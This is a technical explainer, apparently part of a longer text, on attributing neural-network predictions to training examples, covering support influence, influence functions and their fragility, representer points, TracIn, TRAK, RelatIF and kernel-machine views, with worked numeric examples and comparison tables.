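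### Removing an example from the average

In *A Flexible Nadaraya-Watson Head Can Offer Explainable and Calibrated Classification*, Wang and Sabuncu define the support influence of an example as the change in the log loss when the example leaves the support set. The calculation is exact. If the example has a share $w_s$ of the total weight, the probability $P$ of a class becomes

$$P_{-s} = \frac{P - w_s}{1 - w_s} \quad\text{or}\quad P_{-s} = \frac{P}{1 - w_s}$$

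where the left formula applies if the example belongs to that class and the right one if it doesn't. Both hold for any weighted average, including a DWAC. The table applies them to the five-example case, assuming that A is the right answer.

| Example removed | P(A) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | |
| A1 | 0.554 | +0.284 |
| A2 | 0.613 | +0.183 |
| A3 | 0.734 | +0.003 |
| B1 | 0.912 | −0.214 |
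| B2 | 0.792 | −0.074 |

A builder investigating a wrong prediction can sort the support set by this number and look first at the examples that did the most harm. For a live input with no known label, the system can report the change in P(A) instead.

The effect of removing several examples together is not the sum of their separate effects. Removing both A1 and A2 raises the loss by 3.04, although their separate effects sum to only 0.467. When only one is removed, the other can partly replace it.

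All these figures assume that the encoder stays the same. In the earlier scenario where training without A1 moves A2 to a squared distance of 1.5, P(A) would fall by 0.41, to 0.32. Removing A1 from the average would account for 0.18 of that drop, and the change in the encoder for the other 0.23. Support influence measures only the 0.18. An ordinary network has no average of labels, so a training example affects its predictions only through the parameters.

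### Influence functions

The direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the network again without it. For the 54,000 clothing pictures, that would take 54,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from robust statistics. They calculate how the best parameters would shift if the example counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolate to removing it completely. The estimated change in the loss on a test input is

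$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

- $n$ is the number of training examples, $z$ is the one to remove, and $z_{\text{test}}$ is the test input with its label.
- $\hat\theta$ is the list of the network's trained parameters.
- $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss, a list showing how much the loss changes with each parameter.
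- $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around $\hat\theta$.

The gradient for $z$ describes how the loss on $z$ changes with the parameters. Multiplying it by $H^{-1}$ estimates how the parameters would move if $z$ were removed from training. This movement is smaller in directions where it would sharply raise the loss on the other training examples. Multiplying by the test gradient then gives the estimated change in loss on the test example. A positive result means $z$ helped, because removing it would make the prediction worse.

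The simplest case is a model that learns a single number, the average of its training values, by minimising half the squared error. With the values 1, 2 and 6, it learns 3. The gradient for the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1. Dividing the gradient by the number of values gives an estimated shift of −3/3 = −1 from removing the 6, which would put the model at 2. The true result is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The estimated shift is too small because the method assumes a slight change to the data, and removing the 6 removes a third of it. With 1,000 values, the error would be 0.1% of the shift.

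Koh and Liang compared the formula with a search for similar examples, using logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. Two things set the formula apart:

- **Training loss.** An example counts for more if the model fits it badly. Other things being equal, an example whose right label has a probability of 0.5 has 50 times the influence of one at 0.99.
- **The Hessian.** An example also counts for more if few others resist its pull.

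Some training 7s made the model less sure that a test image was a 7. With the encoder fixed, a DWAC's weights can't show this kind of harm, because each example only adds to the probability of its own class.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex, so it has a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't.

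The other obstacle is computation. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would take up about 480 terabytes. Koh and Liang use iterative methods that need only the Hessian's product with a vector, so they never have to build the full matrix. The time then grows with the number of examples times the number of parameters, rather than with the cube of the number of parameters.

### How well the estimates match retraining

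For logistic regression on handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) repeated the comparison with deeper networks. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results for the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on the test image with the highest loss.

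| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG-13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The results also depended on details that a user would rarely know. On a small dataset of iris flowers, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.51 when Basu and colleagues trained without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. With a small network trained on handwritten digits, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

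For ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. Training for two more epochs on all the data changed the loss on one test photograph by 0.679, so noise could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) also examines whether the usual procedures for validating influence functions are sound.

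Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes:

1. Retraining from scratch can end at a different solution from retraining that starts at the current parameters.
2. Most implementations add a small number $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian so that they can invert it, which has the effect of holding the parameters near their current values.
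3. Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The formula extrapolates in a straight line.
5. The iterative methods only approximate the product with $H^{-1}$.

Straight-line extrapolation and approximate solving are genuine errors, but for most networks they were at least ten times smaller than the other gaps. Those gaps arise because the formula and retraining measure different things. Bae and colleagues define what the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters $\theta$ that minimises

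$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} L(z, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

where $\theta^s$ is the trained network's parameters, even if training stopped early. The term $D_i$ penalises changes to the prediction for training example $i$, the middle term rewards fitting $z$ less well, and the last term keeps the parameters close to where they were. In effect, an influence function estimates what would happen if the trained network partly unlearned one example while keeping its other predictions steady.

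The match with this target was much better. The table shows rank correlations on handwritten digits.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the current parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG-13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

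Each network's figures come from removing only 20 randomly chosen examples, most of which probably had little effect, whereas Basu and colleagues tested the examples with the highest estimated influence. That may partly explain why influence scores match retraining even less well here. Still, there is little reason to expect them to predict the effect of retraining a modern network.

Researchers have largely accepted this change of target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies it to language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the classical formula is undefined for large networks, whose Hessian may have no inverse, and treats the usual calculation as an exact influence on the new target. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) estimates the influence of whole groups of examples and tests its estimates against the new target instead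 of against retraining. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes the original form as performing poorly in practice. A good score against the new target is therefore evidence that the calculation is accurate, but not that it predicts the result of retraining without the example.

### Representer points, TracIn and TRAK

**Representer points** divide a class score among the training examples. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) applies the idea to the last layer of a network. If training has minimised the loss plus a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared size of that layer's weights, the score of class $k$ for an input with embedding $h$ is exactly

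$$s_k = \sum_i \alpha_{ik}\, h_i^\top h, \qquad \alpha_{ik} = \frac{[y_i = k] - p_{ik}}{2\lambda n}$$

where $[y_i=k]$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ik}$ is the probability the network gives that class for the example. Examples of class $k$ raise the score and all others lower it, as long as the dot products are positive. The explanation head of Iwata and Yoshikawa has the same form, but learns its $\alpha$ values separately.

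Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.01 and there are 100 training examples. If the model assigns an example's correct label a probability of 0.9, that example gets an $\alpha$ of 0.05. If the probability is 0.5, $\alpha$ is 0.25. The badly fitted example contributes as much with a dot product of 4 as the other does with 20.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that the method could count as intrinsic, because the last layer has to be trained with the penalty. In practice, developers often retrain that layer, so the sum explains the retrained model. The method needs little computation and storage because it uses only the embeddings and the last layer. But the sum doesn't show how an example shaped the encoder. It also doesn't give the effect of removing an example, because the other $\alpha$ values would change. *Data-Centric Prediction Explanation via Kernelized Stein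 Discrepancy* (Sarvmaili, Sajjad and Wu, 2024) also criticizes the method because its explanations tend to describe the class rather than the individual input.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced **TracIn**, which follows the loss on a test input during training. Suppose each step uses one training example. The loss falls from 2.0 to 1.5 when the network trains on A1, rises to 1.6 when it trains on B1, and falls to 1.2 when it trains on A1 again. TracIn credits A1 with 0.9 and B1 with −0.1, which add up to the total drop of 0.8.

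Real training uses minibatches, and *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls the one-example assumption unrealistic. The practical version uses saved copies of the network from different points in training, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of parameters at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The method doesn't require convexity or a Hessian, but it assumes that each step is small enough for the gradient to predict its effect.

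TracIn credits each training example for its contribution during training, which is different from the effect of removing that example. If the training set contains two copies of the same picture, each gets about half the credit, although removing one copy might change almost nothing.

The computation takes one gradient per example at each checkpoint. Storing these gradients for a ResNet-18 and the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 would take about 2.2 terabytes per checkpoint. Sarvmaili and colleagues classify both TracIn and influence functions as impractical for the whole network on a single high-end graphics processor. Pruthi and colleagues reduce the work by using only some of the layers. Sarvmaili and colleagues instead propose comparing how the model's output responds to changes in each input. Their method stores about as many numbers per example as the input has, roughly 3,100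 for CIFAR-10. However, it measures whether the model treats two inputs alike, not what removing a training example would do.

**TRAK** shortens the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, show that for a single trained model it is a special case of influence functions. In their notation, the score of example $i$ for an input $x$ works out as

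$$\phi(x)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

where $\phi(x)$ and $\phi_i$ are the shortened gradients of the model's output for the input and the example, $\Phi$ is the table of all the $\phi_i$, and $p_i$ is the probability of the example's right label. The matrix in the middle replaces the Hessian. With 4,000 numbers per gradient, the 2.2 terabytes would shrink to 0.8 gigabytes.

TRAK assumes that the output changes almost linearly with the parameters. Its accuracy depends heavily on averaging over many trained models, which takes up most of the computing time. The average describes what the training procedure tends to learn from an example, which may differ from what the model that made a disputed decision learned from it.

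### When only the finished model is available

Many people who want to explain a model did not train it. They may have downloaded it with its training data, but have no checkpoints and no practical way to repeat the training. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Wei and colleagues distinguish three situations.

| What the investigator has | What they can measure |
|---|---|
| The training procedure | How much an example contributes, by retraining without it |
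| Checkpoints from training | What happened to the prediction as training went on |
| Only the finished model and the data | How sensitive the finished model is to an example |

Wei and colleagues measure a model's sensitivity to a training example by training the finished model further, both on all the data and on all but that example, and comparing the outputs. Because both versions get extra training, the comparison removes its effect. They average the results over 100 random orderings of the training data, though 10 or 20 would give most of the benefit.

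They then tested how well eight quicker methods reproduced these results on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of short texts. A plain dot product of two gradients, which is TracIn with only the last checkpoint, was often among the best at first, but its accuracy decayed as the further training went on. Most of the influence function methods kept their accuracy for longer but never matched the dot product's peak. TRAK with one model gave poor approximations, presumably in part because it had no other models to average over.

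The attribution methods matched further training much less closely on images and text than on tables, and Wei and colleagues concede that for images and text the two may not be similar at all. Someone who has only a finished image classifier can therefore use attribution scores to suggest which training examples matter, but should check the important ones by training further. Repeating the calculation with different random seeds shows whether the ranking is stable, much as CAIRN does for landmarks.

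### Influential examples can be poor illustrations

Even an accurate influence score may not give a useful explanation. The formula favours badly fitted examples, so it often picks outliers and mislabelled items. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) listed the five most helpful training pictures for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Only 4,869 different pictures filled the 50,000 places in these lists, so many predictions shared the same explanatory pictures. The network also fitted these pictures poorly, giving their labels an average probability of just 0.511.

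RelatIF divides an example's influence by the size of its effect on the parameters:

$$\frac{\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)}{\lVert H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \rVert}$$

Suppose the model has two parameters and only changes to the first matter for the test input. An outlier that moves the parameters by (3, 4) has an influence of 3, while a typical example that moves them by (0.8, 0.6) has an influence of 0.8. Dividing each influence by the length of the movement, 5 for the outlier and 1 for the typical example, gives relative scores of 0.6 and 0.8, so the typical example now ranks first.

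With this change, the lists contained 26,430 different pictures with an average probability of 0.928. Barshan and colleagues recommend plain influence for debugging a model and relative influence for explaining a prediction to a user. Because the relative score no longer estimates the effect of removing an example, the builder has to choose between the two purposes.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, set three minimum requirements for explanations of the form "this is a cat because it resembles this cat":

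1. The ranking of training examples should change when a network with random parameters replaces the trained one. Otherwise it doesn't depend on what the model learned.
2. The top example should have the label that the model predicted.
3. If the builder merges the original classes into two broad ones before training, the top example should still come from the same original class as the input.

| Measure | Changes with the model | Same label | Same original class |
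|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Yes | 37% | 31% |
| RelatIF | Yes | 78% | 66% |
| Dot product of gradients | Yes | 70% | 40% |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |
| Distance between final embeddings | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine similarity across all layers | No | 87% | 74% |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients. Its 99.6% is weaker evidence than its 75% in the last column, because each gradient depends on the example's label. With two classes, the last-layer gradients of examples with different labels point in roughly opposite directions, so the measure almost always picks a training example with the same label. The 75% is stronger evidence because the network was never given the original class labels.

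Influence functions can score low even when their estimates are right, because the training example that most influences a prediction can have a different label from the test example. Similarly, a training image of a 7 can make the model less sure that a test image is a 7. But the low scores do show that users would find such examples baffling.

A DWAC can also fail the second test, because its most heavily weighted example sometimes has a different label from the prediction, as happened for many inputs on Covertype. So a built-in explanation can seem implausible even when the weights it gives are correct.

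*Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) avoids repetition in another way, by choosing training examples jointly to represent a whole group of predictions. A near-copy of an example already in the set therefore adds little. This suits a builder who wants an overview of a model's behaviour, but not someone asking about one decision.

### Deleting personal data and disputing decisions

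Suppose A1 is a patient's medical scan and the patient asks the hospital to delete it. Removing the scan and its embedding from the support set takes effect immediately, but it doesn't undo what the encoder learned from the scan. A low influence score for one prediction doesn't show that the encoder learned nothing from the scan, because the scan may still have affected other predictions.

A builder who expects deletion requests can put personal records only in the support set and keep them out of the encoder's training, much as Yang and colleagues used BERT without fine-tuning it. Deleting a record then removes its entire effect, and support influence gives the exact change in every prediction. If the encoder had been trained on the scan, the hospital would have to retrain it without the scan.

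Someone disputing a decision may claim that the system relied on a bad record, such as a scan with the wrong diagnosis, or that it would have decided differently if it had never learned from that record. These claims need different evidence. For the first, if the prediction is a weighted average, the builder can correct the label, recompute the probability and see within seconds whether the decision changes. An experiment that leaves the encoder unchanged, such as the wrapper-box removal experiment, can't establish the second.

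Retraining without a record can show whether it affected a prediction, but a neural network needs several runs, because two runs on identical data can give different answers. A practical approach is to use influence scores to pick about ten suspicious records, then retrain five times without each one and five times with all the data. That takes 55 training runs, which is feasible for a small classifier. This approach could still miss an important record that the scores ranked too low, and it wouldn't detect records that matter only in combination. For a large model, the realistic options are to retrain without one specific record or group, or to report an estimate and label it as one.

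### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

If ordinary networks already predicted by comparing inputs with training examples, special designs would seem unnecessary. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proves a result that appears to say this. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a network, by repeatedly moving the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. As the steps become infinitely small, the finished model's output approaches

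$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \int \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x_i)\, dt$$

The path kernel $K$ is large if the same parameter changes affected the outputs for $x$ and $x_i$ similarly throughout training. $a_i$ averages how strongly the loss on example $i$ pushed the output for that example, and $b$ is the output before training. Domingos describes a network's weights as a "superposition of the training examples" and argues that this makes deep networks much easier to interpret.

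In a standard kernel machine, $a_i$ and $b$ are fixed numbers, but here they depend on the input $x$, as Domingos acknowledges. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) notes that it is therefore still under discussion whether such models are kernel machines in the usual sense.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, show that real training steps are large enough to introduce significant error into the earlier approximation. Their version is exact for steps of any size, provided the network starts with the same output for every input. In general it gives one kernel machine for each training step, and these combine into a single one if the derivative of the loss with respect to the output stays constant. Bell and colleagues prove that this condition holds for classifiers trained with the log loss whose output is the logarithm of the class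 probabilities.

Computing the sum requires the network's parameters at every training step. A ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 in minibatches of 128 takes about 39,000 steps, so its saved parameters would occupy about 1.7 terabytes. Bell and colleagues computed the kernel for small image networks and used it to study why networks can be very confident on inputs far from their training data.

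The sum describes how training produced the output, much as TracIn does. A tiny model shows why its terms can mislead. The model multiplies its input by a single number, which starts at zero. Its two training examples are input 1 with target 2 and input 2 with target 1, so no single number fits both. Gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.1 gives the following outputs for a new input of 3.

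| Training steps | Contribution of the example with input 1 | Contribution of the example with input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 1.80 |
| 100 | 36.48 | −34.08 | 2.40 |
| 200 | 72.48 | −70.08 | 2.40 |

By step 100, the model has almost stopped changing, but the two examples keep pulling it in opposite directions, so their contributions keep growing. The contributions add up exactly at every step, but training for 100 steps without the example with input 2 would raise the output by only 3.6, from 2.4 to 6.0, not by 34. This is less of a problem for a network that can fit all its training examples, because the examples pull less as their errors shrink.

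Unlike a DWAC, the finished network also doesn't look up training examples to make a prediction. A user who saw the complete sum would have to make sense of tens of thousands of positive and negative terms, with a similarity measure based on millions of parameters. The theorem usefully links neural networks to kernel methods, but it doesn't give an ordinary network a built-in explanation.

### Choosing a method

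| Question | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples did this prediction use, and how much? | The weights of a DWAC or Nadaraya-Watson head | They don't explain why the encoder finds the examples similar |
| What would the prediction be if this example left the support set? | Support influence | The encoder still reflects the example |
| What would a network trained without this example predict? | Retraining several times, with influence functions to pick candidates | Many training runs, and the scores may miss important examples |
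| What does this training procedure tend to learn from the example? | TRAK with many models | It describes the procedure, not one particular model |
| When did the example help or harm during training? | TracIn | It needs checkpoints and doesn't give the effect of removal |
| How sensitive is a downloaded model to the example? | Further training with and without it | Quicker estimates are weak for images and text |
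| How do the examples add up to the last layer's score? | Representer points | The last layer needs a penalty on its weights, and often retraining |
| Which training examples should a user of an ordinary network see? | Cosine similarity of gradients, or RelatIF | Neither estimates the effect of removal |
| Which training labels might be wrong? | Influence functions | Someone has to check each suspect |
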